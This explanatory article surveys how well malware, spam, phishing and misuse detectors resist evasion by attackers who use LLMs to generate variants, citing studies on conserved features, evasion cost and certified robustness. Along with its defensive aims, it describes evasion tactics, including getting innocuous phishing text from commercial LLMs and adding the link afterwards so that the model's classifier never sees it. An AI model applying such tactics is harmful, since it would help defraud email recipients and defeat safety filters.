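# Do detectors of malicious intent hold up against attackers who can generate endless variations?

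## What intent-level detectors look at and what "invariant" means

Malicious-intent detection is the automatic screening of messages, programs and requests for signs that their author means harm. Spam filters, antivirus products and the filters that AI companies put around their chatbots all do this. For most of their history, such detectors recognised features of earlier attacks, such as a phrase, a file layout or a stretch of code. A newer kind looks at what the attacker is trying to get and whether the surrounding story makes sense. Their builders often call these features invariant, meaning that they stay the same while attackers change everything else. Large language models (LLMs) can vary a text or a program endlessly at almost no cost, which makes invariance far more valuable, if it exists.

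### One fake invoice

Dana keeps the books at a small printing firm. An email arrives from the accounts department of a paper supplier that the firm has used for years:

> Hi Dana, I attach invoice 4471 for the March delivery. We have moved banks, so please use the account on this invoice from now on. If you can settle it by Friday, your next order will ship on time. Thanks, Tom, Northfield Paper

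Nobody at Northfield sent the email. The sender's domain has a hyphen that Northfield's lacks, and the account belongs to a thief. *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam*, a 2017 notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), gives "Bogus Invoice Scheme" and "Supplier Swindle" as names for the trick. It is a form of business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or trading partner, or take over the real one's mailbox. IC3 puts losses from business email compromise at $3 billion for 2025.

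A detector has several levels of evidence to work from here:

- The words: "moved banks", "settle it by Friday", the grammar, the layout of the invoice.
- Sender and link structure: the hyphenated domain, the servers that relayed the message, the attachment.
- The action requested: pay an invoice, into a new account.
- The goal: the printing firm's money ends up with someone to whom it owes nothing.
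- The fit with Dana's dealings. Was there a March delivery? Does Northfield number its invoices like this, and has it ever tied shipping to payment by Friday?

The words and the layout are surface features, which can change while the attack still does the same thing. The action and the goal are intent-level features, which reflect what the attacker wants to achieve. The fit, or plausibility, is how well a message matches what its recipient would expect from the claimed sender, purpose and context. Sender structure falls between surface and intent-level features, because the thief can swap one lookalike domain for another but cannot use Northfield's own mail system without breaking into it.

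### What cheap text changes

IC3's notice asks victims to report "poorly worded or grammatically incorrect e-mails", but bad writing has become a less reliable cue. AI now generates more than half of spam, according to Columbia Engineering's account of a 2025 study by researchers at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks. The study's lead author says attackers mostly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors "rather than altering attack strategies".

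Fraudulent messages often had bad grammar and repeated the same text, but fraud requires neither. When a person needed minutes to write each version, a campaign sent out thousands of near-identical copies, and a report of one helped filters catch the rest. An LLM can write a different message for each recipient. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LLM-generated phishing, describes such rewriting as separating the attacker's objective from the cues that expose it. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier work in which LLM rephrasing substantially lowered the accuracy of three older filters (Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint).

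*PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to write 14,672 phishing emails, each tailored to a real researcher's public profile. The widely used filter RSpamd caught 42 of them, compared with about half of the emails in an older phishing collection. But the rules RSpamd triggers most often concern transport and formatting, such as wrong dates and invisible text, so much of the drop may come from the new emails lacking these faults rather than from how they are worded.

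Defenders therefore place their hope in the other levels. The strongest version of their argument is that an attacker can change the wording of an attack but not its goal. The thief can phrase the email a million ways, but every version that earns anything must get Dana to send money to an account the thief controls. A detector that looks for that request would rely on a conserved feature, one that the attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the attack. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, make the same argument about Android malware, where code changes while "the underlying malicious intent remains relatively stable". Liu and colleagues make it about email, and they look for the stable signal in contradictions between a message's claims and outside facts.

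Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) makes the industry version of the argument, using a phishing campaign that the company's filters blocked in August 2025. The campaign hid its code in an image file, encoded as strings of business words such as "revenue" and "shares". Microsoft's analysts judged that an LLM had probably written the code. They argued that the filters rely on infrastructure, behaviour and message context, which remain "largely unaffected by an attacker's use of AI". But the signals they list include an email addressed to its own sender with the real targets in blind copy, an image file posing as a PDF, and a redirect to a domain with a known phishing record. None of these is the attacker's goal, and the attacker could drop any of them from the next campaign. The case shows that the signals remained when an LLM wrote the payload, which is a much weaker finding than that attackers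 can't avoid them.

### Invariant under which changes?

Write f for a detector and f(x) for its verdict on an item x, either "flag" or "pass". Let T be a change to the item, and let 𝒯 be a stated set of such changes. The detector is invariant over 𝒯 if

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every T in 𝒯.

The equation means that no change in the set alters the verdict. The hard part is choosing the set. A detector can be invariant to synonyms and still be fooled by a new greeting, so "invariant" means almost nothing unless the set is specified. Invariance also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a detector that flags every email satisfies the equation.

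Most formal work on the set has come from people who design attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines a realistic attack as a sequence of changes, chosen from those available to the attacker, after which the program still does its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so the paper instead uses a suite of tests that both versions must pass. For the invoice, the equivalent test would be whether the new version is still a request for Dana to pay the thief's account.

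They add that the changes must survive routine clean-up of the file and that the result must look genuine to a human inspector. They call this last condition "plausibility", which differs from fit with a recipient's expectations. *DroidBreaker* (2026), an attack on Android malware detectors, treats neither condition as a strict requirement, partly because nobody has validated the human-inspection condition empirically. This disagreement matters to defenders because every condition on the attacker shrinks 𝒯, and it is easier for a detector to be invariant over a smaller set.

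Three choices of 𝒯 matter in practice, and they turn one claim into three.

Let T be the passage of time. The question is then whether a feature that predicted fraud some years ago still predicts it on later data, when attackers have changed for reasons of their own. If so, it is stable over time. The equation needs some stretching here, because nobody takes an old email and ages it. The whole population of attacks changes instead. Zheng and colleagues therefore use a statistical condition from the theory of invariant learning. With y for the true label, φ(x) for the representation that the detector extracts, and e and e′ for any two periods, it reads

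E[y | φ(x), e] = E[y | φ(x), e′].

A representation is invariant if an item with that representation is as likely to be malicious in one period as in another. A change in that likelihood is concept drift. Zheng and colleagues study only natural drift and exclude attackers who exploit knowledge of the detector.

Now let T be a rewriting that keeps the goal. Because T changes a single item, it is easy to test by rewording or recoding a known attack and checking whether the verdict holds. If it does, the detector is stable under rewriting. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rearrange 500 of their phishing emails, moving the greeting, the pretext (the story that makes the request look normal), the request and the link, while keeping the claimed sender and the purpose. One version of HelpHed, a detector that learns from content and format features, had caught 96.3% of the full collection but caught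 only 1.6% of the rearranged emails. Their own system, PiMRef, went from 86.4% to 81.0%. ChatSpamDetector, which uses GPT-4 to reason about impersonation and suspicious requests, fell from 76.0% to 47.6%. That drop of more than a third weakens the hope that a detector will be stable under rewriting if it analyzes meaning.

Finally, let 𝒯 be the set of all changes that an adaptive attacker has the money and effort to make. An adaptive attacker alters the attack in response to the particular detector and uses its verdicts to look for a way around it. The set includes rewording, a different pretext, a phone call instead of the email, and weeks of work to get into Northfield's real mailbox. A detector that still predicts well across this set is stable under attack. Because only money and effort limit the set, a claim of stability must state the evasion cost, which is the least that an attacker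 must spend or give up to turn a detected attack into an undetected one that still works.

A feature that is stable under attack is also stable under any rewriting that is practical for the attacker, but the reverse does not hold. Stability over time implies neither. A feature may last ten years only because nobody had a reason to change it, and attackers gain a reason once a popular filter depends on it.

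### Who writes the evidence

Detectors can't observe intent, so they have to infer it from evidence, much of which the attacker has written. Suppose Northfield really had moved banks. Its honest email to Dana could match the thief's word for word. The difference would be who owns the account, and a detector can't tell that from the email's text.

"Intent" in a detector's name therefore usually means something more modest. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) tested four LLMs on only the subject and body of each email. It defined intent as what the attacker wants the recipient to do, and sorted phishing into a few types: follow a link, open an attachment, move to another channel such as the phone, or something else. GPT-4o-mini judged 97% of emails correctly when the prompt only asked whether they were malicious, and 93% when the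 prompt also described the intent types. With 100 emails in the final test set, that gap is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that describing the intent types helped detection. The emails came from old public collections, and their senders were not trying to fool an LLM.

PiMRef checks the sender's claimed identity against a record that the attacker does not write. It extracts that identity from the email, looks up the organisation's official email domains, and raises an alarm if the sender's actual domain is not among them and the email asks the recipient to do something. When Liu and colleagues removed the requirement that the email request an action, false alarms on a collection of benign emails rose from 1.2% to 13.8%, while the share of phishing caught barely changed.

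The rule would work on Dana's email if the knowledge base had an entry for Northfield. It would not flag the email if the thief had broken into Tom's real mailbox, because the claim and the domain would match. Liu and colleagues say that their system does not cover such compromises and that these call for other signals, such as the sender's history and controls on the payment process.

Plausibility also has a weakness, because attackers deliberately make their messages plausible. The FBI's page *Business email compromise* describes the fraud as a message that appears to come from a known source making a legitimate request. Tailoring a message to its recipient used to take manual research, but Czybik, Kouam and colleagues automated it in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), using web searches and an LLM, for about $0.03 an email. In an experiment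 with 7,700 participants, the tailored emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. Public facts about Dana are therefore cheap to include. Northfield's invoice history is not public, so a check against it is harder for an attacker to pass.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a filter screens 10,000 emails, of which 100 are malicious.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
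|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of malicious items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. A detector that flags 90 of 100 malicious items and 99 of 9,900 benign ones has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Either rate means little without the other. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the detector D-Fence caught 788 of 794 phishing emails in one collection, but it also flagged 2,043 of 2,103 benign ones.

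Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 90 of 189, or 48%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.62 here. F1 depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test data. On 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign emails, the same filter with the same two rates would have an F1 of 0.94. Many published test sets are close to balanced, unlike real inboxes.

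Most detectors produce a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. AUC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a random malicious item scores higher than a random benign one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC averages over every threshold, including many that no mail administrator would tolerate, a detector can have a high AUC and still have a poor detection rate at 1% false positives.

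Attack success rate measures how often attackers succeed. Suppose attackers rewrite the 90 emails the filter caught, and 36 of the new versions get through with the request intact. The rate is 36 of 90, or 40%. Some papers instead divide by all 100 emails and count the 10 that got through unaltered, which gives 46%. Either way, a version that evades the filter but no longer asks for the money counts as a failure for the attacker.

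### What "goal" means for programs, emails and prompts

The evidence on invariance comes from three settings, and "goal" means something different in each. In malware detection, the item is a program and the goal is what it does to the device or its owner. Zheng and colleagues compare two versions of the Android adware Airpush. The 2014 version used a timer to push notifications every 24 hours, while a later one, written to get around new limits in Android 8.0, relied on system broadcasts to restart itself. Both fetched advertisements from a remote address and kept showing them, which a tester can observe by running the program. In spam and phishing, the item is a message and the goal is what the recipient should do and who gains by it. The text contains the request, but not other parts of the goal, such as who owns a bank account. With requests to language models, the item is a prompt or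 a conversation, and the goal is what the person will do with the answer. A misuse classifier (a model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful use) has to judge the item, but the prompt may contain no trace of the goal. To produce their phishing emails, Liu and colleagues asked commercial LLMs only for friendly, personalised invitations. An attacker would add the malicious link afterwards, so neither the model nor its classifier would have access to it.

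## Listing what the attacker must keep and pricing the rest

Defenders can check a claim of invariance on paper before they train or test anything. They first state the attacker's goal concretely enough that everyone would agree when an attack has failed. Then they list what the attack needs to reach that goal. For each item, they ask whether the attacker could use something else instead, and how much money, how much time or how many victims the attacker would lose by switching.

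For the fake Northfield invoice, the goal is to get the printing firm's money into an account that the thief can empty. A first attempt at the list might look like this:

| The fraud needs | Possible substitute | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that reads like a supplier's | Any other such wording | Cents, with an LLM |
| A sender Dana takes for Northfield | Another lookalike domain, or Tom's real mailbox | A few dollars, or a break-in |
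| A way to reach Dana | A phone call or a letter | Somebody's time |
| A reason to pay | Another story, or another supplier's name | Some research |
| An account the thief can empty | Another such account | Depends on how hard accounts are to get |
| A payment by Dana | None | The fraud fails |

The payment is the only part of the fraud the attacker can't replace. The attacker needs an account to receive it but can swap one account for another, so a blacklist of known criminal accounts makes the fraud more expensive but doesn't end it. The attacker can also change the story and the supplier's name. Many people would count these as part of the message's meaning, so even features that go well beyond wording can be easy to change.

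Features that an attacker must keep may also be common in benign items. Honest suppliers ask Dana for payment every week, so a filter that flagged every such request would catch all invoice fraud but be useless. Some email detectors therefore look at relations, such as who asks whom to pay into which account. A good feature has to be both hard for attackers to change and rare in benign items. Research on malicious PDFs shows that a feature can meet one of these requirements and fall far short of the other.

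### Conserved features in malicious PDFs

The list for Dana's email came from common sense. For malicious files, software can make the list because it can test whether an attack still works. A malicious PDF often carries a script that exploits a flaw in the PDF reader. A sandbox, an isolated test machine, opens the file and records whether anything harmful happens.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) used a sandbox to study four detectors of malicious PDFs. Two of them use file structure. A PDF is a tree of objects, and a structural path is the route from the root to one of them. For example, /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when the file opens. The detector SL2013 checks which of 6,087 common paths a file contains. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths that mean the same thing, leaving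 961. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size, its author field and counts of certain keywords. One version uses the numbers themselves, and the other records only whether each number is zero. On ordinary test files, all four detectors had an AUC above 99.9%.

The main attack in the study was EvadeML, built by earlier researchers. It takes a malicious PDF and makes random variants by deleting, inserting and swapping objects. The sandbox checks whether each variant still does harm, the detector scores it, and EvadeML makes the next round of variants from the most promising ones. EvadeML has access to the detector's scores but not its inner workings. If a detector withstands EvadeML, that is evidence that it is stable under attack, but only against object edits.

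Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML on 100 malicious PDFs and counted how many it failed to get past each detector:

| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML's variants | Retrained on a simulated attacker | Simulated attacker, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not applicable |
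| PDFRate, zero or not | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

So an AUC above 99.9% was compatible with losing 98 of 100 files to an attacker who tried. Retraining on EvadeML's own output repaired the damage, but it means running a slow attack over and over, and it prepares the detector for that attack in particular. Most research on robust machine learning uses a cheaper stand-in, a simulated attacker who edits the list of features directly. In this study the simulated attacker looks for the feature list x that minimises

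f(x) + λ c(x_M, x),

where f(x) is the detector's score (lower means more benign), x_M is the original malicious file's feature list, c measures how far x has moved from it, and λ sets how much that distance counts. Each successful evasion joins the training data, and the cycle repeats until the attacker finds nothing new or a set number of rounds has passed.

That formula doesn't require the file to stay malicious, so the simulated attacker can "evade" by deleting the script that does the damage. Tong and colleagues fix this by forbidding changes to conserved features, adding the constraint that x_i must equal x_{M,i} for each conserved feature i. Applying the constraint requires a list of the conserved features.

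Tong and colleagues deleted a malicious PDF's objects one at a time and opened each damaged copy in a sandbox. If the copy still did harm, the attack did not need the deleted object. If the deletion stopped the attack, they put a benign object from another file in the deleted object's place, and if the harm returned, they counted the original object as unnecessary too. Different malicious files depend on different features, so they pooled the results and dropped a feature if the files that could do without it outnumbered the files that needed it by at least three to one. This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for the version of PDFRate with binary features.

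A standard statistical method found few of these. Sparse regularisation trains a detector while penalising it for each feature it uses, so that only the most useful ones remain. When Tong and colleagues tuned it to keep eight of SL2013's features, only three were conserved. It had to keep 510 to include all eight conserved features. The method selects features that separate malicious from benign files in the collection. A missing author name does that well because malware writers seldom fill in the field, but they could easily do so. /Pages, the branch that holds a document's pages, is on the conserved list even though ordinary PDFs have it too. A collection of past files doesn't show what would have happened if the attacker had changed something. The sandbox makes the change and shows the result, which brings the procedure closer to a search for causal features than for correlates.

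Conserved features make a poor detector by themselves. A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features withstood EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of malicious files with its threshold set to flag 4% of benign ones. Checking only for JavaScript also withstood the attack, but missed 14% of malicious files at the same false-positive rate. The features were more useful as a constraint on the simulated attacker, where they raised robustness to EvadeML from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. Accuracy fell only slightly. AUC stayed above 99.9% for SL2013 and at about 99.8% for Hidost, though some detection was lost at very low false-positive rates.

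An expert guessing the list would probably name the JavaScript features. Tong and colleagues also tested that shorter list. With it, SL2013 scored perfectly against EvadeML but Hidost scored only 53%, so a plausible guess can be badly incomplete.

### Attacks on the conserved features themselves

By definition, a conserved feature is one that the attacker can't change *in isolation*. The sandbox procedure deletes or replaces one item at a time and never moves the script elsewhere, so it establishes that the attack needs an item without a thorough search for substitutes.

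Reverse Mimicry, another attack in the study, exploits that gap. It inserts the malicious script into a benign PDF, sometimes at paths that SL2013 and Hidost do not record. It got a sizeable share of files past the detectors that relied on conserved features alone. Tong and colleagues also wrote an attack to defeat PDFRate's conserved features. It spells certain tags in an alternative notation that the PDF standard allows but the tested implementation of PDFRate did not recognise. Detection by conserved features alone fell to 0%, although the script was still in the file and still ran. A detector's measurement of a feature can therefore be easy to fool even when the attack cannot work without that feature.

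The zero-or-not version of PDFRate, retrained with its conserved features fixed, still caught 98% of the files in that attack. Tong and colleagues call this remarkable and suggest that conserved features may be only part of the solution. Their results support this, since retraining on the simulated attacker *without* fixing any conserved features caught 100% of the same files. The retraining itself seems to explain the detector's success, presumably because it made the detector rely on many features. However, this attack makes one fixed change and doesn't search for a way around the retrained detector, so the 98% shows that the detector handled an unexpected change, but not that it is stable under attack.

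Preparing for one real attack gave much weaker protection against others. The detectors retrained on EvadeML's variants met MalGAN, an attack in which a neural network learns which benign features to add, and in most cases they caught none of its files. The detectors retrained with conserved features fixed caught them all. (MalGAN's "files" here were lists of features, not actual PDFs, although adding the corresponding objects to a real file should be feasible.)

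### A worked example with prices

An attacker must keep few of the items on the list, so most of the work is pricing changes to the others. Suppose a phishing email has three cues that a filter can recognise. The prices in this example are invented.

- Urgent wording, which the attacker can drop for $0.
- A link to a fake login page, which the attacker can replace by a phone call for $20, as real phishers have started to do.
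- A lookalike domain, which the attacker can replace by a hijacked account for $200.

One rule flags any email with at least two of the three cues. The cheapest way to evade it is to drop the urgent wording and replace the link, which leaves one cue and costs the attacker $20. Another rule ignores urgent wording and flags any email with either of the other two cues. To evade it, the attacker has to remove both, which costs $220.

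The dearer rule also flags more honest mail, because a single cue is enough to trigger it. Say that 10% of benign emails sound urgent, that 2% contain a link which the filter mistakes for a fake login page, and that 0.5% come from a domain which it mistakes for a lookalike. If these mistakes occur independently, the rates work out as follows, with a domain-only rule added for comparison:

| The filter flags | Evasion cost | False-positive rate | False alarms per 9,900 benign emails |
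|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three cues | $20 | 0.26% | 26 |
| Link or domain | $220 | 2.49% | 247 |
| Domain alone | $200 | 0.50% | 50 |

A rule that ignores the wording and needs only one cue to flag an email costs 11 times as much to evade and raises almost 10 times as many false alarms. Checking the domain alone achieves $200 of that $220 evasion cost with a fifth of the false alarms, but it would miss every phishing email sent from a hijacked account, including those that still carry the fake login link. A filter's designer has to weigh both columns when choosing between these rules, because choosing by evasion cost alone would lead to the wrong rule for many inboxes.

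The prices also depend on the size of the campaign, because a phone call costs $20 for each recipient, while one hijacked account can send many emails. For n recipients, the two-cue rule costs the attacker 20n dollars or 200 dollars, whichever is less, and the link-or-domain rule costs 20n + 200 dollars. With 1,000 recipients, that is $200 against $20,200, or 20 cents against about $20 per recipient. The link-or-domain rule could therefore end mass phishing, since a mass phisher would give up at that price, but it would barely affect a thief with one tailored invoice for $40,000, who would readily pay $220.

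### Minimal evasion cost on real phishing sites

In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) did this arithmetic for detectors trained on a public collection of 11,055 real websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites. Each site has 30 features, each labeled suspicious, neutral or legitimate.

Their costs are units of effort, not dollars. One unit is a change that a phisher can make within a day. Moving a feature of the page itself one step towards "legitimate" costs 1, and moving it two steps costs 2. For features such as the domain's age or the site's traffic, one step costs 4, because such changes take weeks and most phishing campaigns are over within three days. For a phishing site x that the detector f catches, the minimal evasion cost is

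MEC(x) = min { C(x → x′) : f(x′) = legitimate },

where C(x → x′) adds up the costs of all the changes that turn x into x′. A search that always extends the cheapest sequence of changes first finds the exact minimum. The attacker in this model may only remove suspicious signs, not plant new ones, so a freer attacker could do at least as well.

The four classifiers ranged from logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Their AUCs ranged from 0.979 to 0.995, and the median minimal evasion cost was 2 for all four. Over 80% of the changes in the lowest-cost evasions were to just three features. For one of the tree-based models, these were where the page's links lead, the state of its security certificate and how its form handles the data visitors enter. All three are features of the page or its set-up, and a phisher can change them in hours or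 days.

Allagan and colleagues prove a theorem about why a better classifier does not help. Let c_min be the cost of the cheapest single change to any feature. Suppose that a share α of the phishing sites a classifier catches could get past it through one change at that cost. Then

Pr(MEC ≤ c_min) ≥ α,

and if α is at least one half, the median evasion cost can be no higher than c_min. The same bound holds for any other classifier that meets the condition. While a cheap change still suffices for many sites, a cleverer algorithm cannot raise what those sites' owners must pay. Defenders have to remove the feature, make it harder to fake, or make the change dearer.

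The theorem comes close to restating its own premise, and Allagan and colleagues describe the proof as elementary. A classifier that ignored every low-cost feature would not meet that premise. The theorem also doesn't explain the median cost of 2, which was measured. With all 30 features, about 31% of the caught sites could evade at a cost of 1, which is too few to determine the median. The study's main finding is that four quite different models could all be evaded at low cost, mostly through the same kind of feature.

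Removing features made the detectors less accurate, and keeping one cheap feature cancelled most of the intended gain in robustness. One reduced set kept eight features. Most were expensive to change, such as the domain's age, but the set also included the security certificate, which a phisher can get for free. Accuracy fell from between 93% and 97% to between 87% and 90%, while the median evasion cost stayed at 2, and almost every cheapest evasion now started with the certificate. In a stricter version, where attackers could not make the expensive features look fully legitimate, 17% to 19% of the caught sites had no affordable way past the three tree-based models. These were mostly sites whose certificate already looked legitimate, so the attacker had nothing to gain by improving it.

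These figures have large caveats. The collection dates from 2015, the search edits feature values without rebuilding any websites, and it assumes that the attacker can consult the detector's verdicts without limit. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024), in *Multi-SpacePhish*, considered how much effort evasion takes the phisher and got a milder result. They tested 18 phishing-site detectors against 12 kinds of evasion. The realistic, low-effort ones lowered detection by 3% to 10%, and had no effect on some detectors. Detection fell from 0.95 to 0 in one case, but only when they combined changes to the website with direct changes to the detector's features, and changing features directly requires access to the system that processes the data. The contrast suggests that Allagan and colleagues leave out part of the attacker's effort, which is finding out which two changes will work.

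### Spam's bottleneck was a bank

The best evidence involving real money comes from spam that advertises goods. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) listed everything a spam-advertised shop needs after someone clicks: a domain name, servers, a way to take card payments and a supplier who ships the goods. They gathered almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010, traced the shops selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software, and bought from them more than 100 times to see which banks received the payments.

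For each resource, Levchenko and colleagues asked how many alternatives the spammers had and what it cost to switch. Domains cost less than $1 each in bulk, and roughly 900 accredited registrars sold them. Servers were even cheaper, because criminals could rent hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10 per thousand. Card payments were harder to replace, because a shop that takes cards needs a merchant account at a bank, and few banks knowingly accept shops that sell through spam. Three banks handled payment for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. Opening a new account took days or weeks, and they found no provider that would do it in under five days.

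Counting providers is not enough to find a bottleneck, because spammers may be able to switch easily. One registrar had sold almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but any spammer it turned away could go elsewhere for a dollar. Levchenko and colleagues proposed a "financial blacklist" under which American card-issuing banks would refuse certain transactions with the few banks that served spammers. They estimated that investigators making test purchases could update the list faster than shops could open new accounts.

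Brand owners and card networks soon tried something similar. A company would buy a counterfeit of its own product, identify the merchant account that took the payment and complain to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales networks for two years while this went on. It reported that a seller could replace a lost domain within minutes for a few dollars, but a seller who lost a bank could spend weeks finding another and forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars that the bank had held back as security.

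McCoy and colleagues looked at what happened after merchant accounts went out of use, comparing 48 that had drawn complaints with 185 that had not. Without a complaint, the seller's next sale went through the same bank 36% of the time. After a complaint, this happened in 5 of 48 cases (10%). In 33 cases the seller had moved to another bank, and in 10 the researchers could no longer buy anything.

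Software sellers suffered most, because one manufacturer targeted every network and complained again each time a new account appeared. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," one seller wrote on a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for pirated software. Savage (2013), a co-author of both studies, reports in his slides that 90% of the software programs shut down. Pharmacies faced a less persistent campaign and mostly found other banks.

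The sellers adapted. Some pharmacies began to telephone new customers or ask for a scanned identity document to weed out investigators. One affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were now being completed. Others sold generic drugs so that brand owners had no grounds for complaint. Many disguised what they sold by miscoding payments. In 2010, close to 90% of pharmacy payments had carried the correct category code, but by the end of the study about 70% carried a wrong one. According to a talk by McCoy (2016), the payment processors behind counterfeit shops were by then sharing blacklists of suspected investigators. Each of these moves worked to some degree, but nearly all of them reduced sales or added risk.

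Leaving the card networks altogether was harder. Sellers tried money transfers, PayPal and Bitcoin, without much success. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) found the same reluctance to change payment methods in the leaked customer database of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted the service's access to PayPal, it turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to follow.

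Of the evidence on evasion costs, this comes closest to showing stability under real attack, because the attackers were criminals responding to actual losses. But the bank's name was not in the email, so no spam filter could have used it, and investigators learned it only by buying something. The bottleneck was also specific to businesses whose willing customers pay by card. Dana's thief needs a bank account but no merchant account, so the cost of evasion would have to be worked out again. The number of customers a seller lost by using Bitcoin in 2016 is also a poor guide to the loss today.

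### Detectors built to be robust

Some researchers build detectors that certain changes provably can't evade, rather than building detectors first and then measuring how hard they are to evade. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted to guarantee, for example, that the detector still flags a malicious PDF whatever an attacker inserts under any one main branch of the file. Their method calculates an upper limit on the detector's error over all the changes the guarantee covers and trains the detector to lower that limit, whereas ordinary retraining only tries out example attacks. The method therefore covers attacks that nobody has thought of, provided they stay within those changes.

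Averaged over three such guarantees, the method could prove that 92.27% of malicious test files would stay flagged. The resulting detector was 99.74% accurate overall, but its false-positive rate was 0.56%, while the best ordinary PDF detectors stay under 0.1%. On 100,000 benign files, that would be 560 false alarms instead of fewer than 100. The rate is still far lower than in two earlier studies cited by Chen and colleagues, in which retraining on attacks raised it to 67% for Android malware and 85% for PDFs.

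They also tested attackers who could make edits the guarantees did not cover. An improved version of the EvadeML attack needed up to 21 times as many edits to get past the robust detector as to get past ordinary ones. When they adapted the attack to the guarantees, the factor dropped to 3.7. Software makes these edits, so the attacker mostly just needs more computing time.

A stronger guarantee would hold for any number of changes. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, get one for Windows malware from a simple asymmetry: an attacker who has only the finished program, not its source code, can easily add things to it but can't easily take things out. Write φ(P) for a program's features, f for the detector's score and τ for the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The detector is robust if, for every program P′ that the attacker can make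 from P,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

An attacker can't lower a detector's score if they can't lower any feature and the score never falls when a feature rises. Gimenez and colleagues call such features and detectors monotonic. The number of imported functions is a monotonic feature because attackers can add imports but can't readily remove them, whereas the *proportion* of some byte in the program's text is not, because adding other text lowers it.

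Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 suitable features by hand. Making the detectors monotonic, which provides the guarantee, lowered the AUC from 92.3% to 76.2% for boosted decision trees and from 89.9% to 69.0% for neural networks. None of eight automated attacks evaded the monotonic detectors, but none evaded the ordinary neural network either. A random forest on the same 40 features resisted the attacks 98.5% of the time with an AUC of 94.6%, and Gimenez and colleagues judge it the best compromise. In these tests, most of the robustness came from choosing features that are hard for an attacker to lower, and the mathematical guarantee accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

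The loss may be avoidable. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any robust detector, however accurate, can be rewritten as a monotonic one if its features are first processed in the right way. The right processing is hard to find. They tried learning it from 1,033 examples of altered malware, and their system reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted 96% of the attacks. A simpler approach kept only the features that no example attack had lowered. A random forest trained on the full set of features had an AUC of 96.2% and resisted 81% of the attacks. Trained on only the remaining features, it resisted all of them, and its AUC fell by only one point, to 95.2%. But the features were chosen using known attacks, so this approach isn't guaranteed to work against new ones.

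Even the proven guarantee depends on estimates of how hard each change is for the attacker. Those estimates assume the attacker doesn't have the source code, but the malware's author does and can remove an import by rewriting the program. LLMs make this assumption less safe than it was because they can rewrite programs with little effort.

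## Training a detector on features that stay stable

Researchers can choose features by hand from 40 properties of a Windows program, but many detectors use thousands, so researchers have looked for a training method that finds the stable features automatically. Most start from invariant learning, which uses data from several periods or places and keeps the features whose relationship to the label is the same in all of them. This approach doesn't require knowing what attackers find hard to change.

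### Why ordinary training picks the wrong cue

Most detectors come from empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard way to train a classifier. The trainer collects labelled examples, measures the detector's error on each with a loss function ℓ, and adjusts the detector f to make the average error as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

All n examples go into one pool, so it makes no difference whether an email arrived last week or two years ago.

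Suppose a defender has email from two periods, each half malicious and half benign, and two yes-or-no cues (the numbers are invented). The goal cue is a request to pay into a new account. It appears in 80% of malicious emails and 20% of benign ones in both periods, so it matches the label 80% of the time. The wording cue is a set of stock phrases from a popular scam kit, and it matches the label 95% of the time in the first period and 85% in the second.

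In the pooled data, the wording cue is right in 90% of emails and the goal cue in 80%. If their errors are independent, only the wording cue is right in 18% of emails and only the goal cue in 8%, so a detector trained on both with ERM follows the wording whenever they disagree. Adding the goal cue therefore changes the detector's confidence but not its verdicts.

After deployment, scammers stop using the phrases and honest firms' writing assistants start using them, so the wording cue now matches the label only 10% of the time.

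| Verdict based on | First period | Second period | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording cue (ordinary training) | 95% | 85% | 10% |
| Goal cue | 80% | 80% | 80% |

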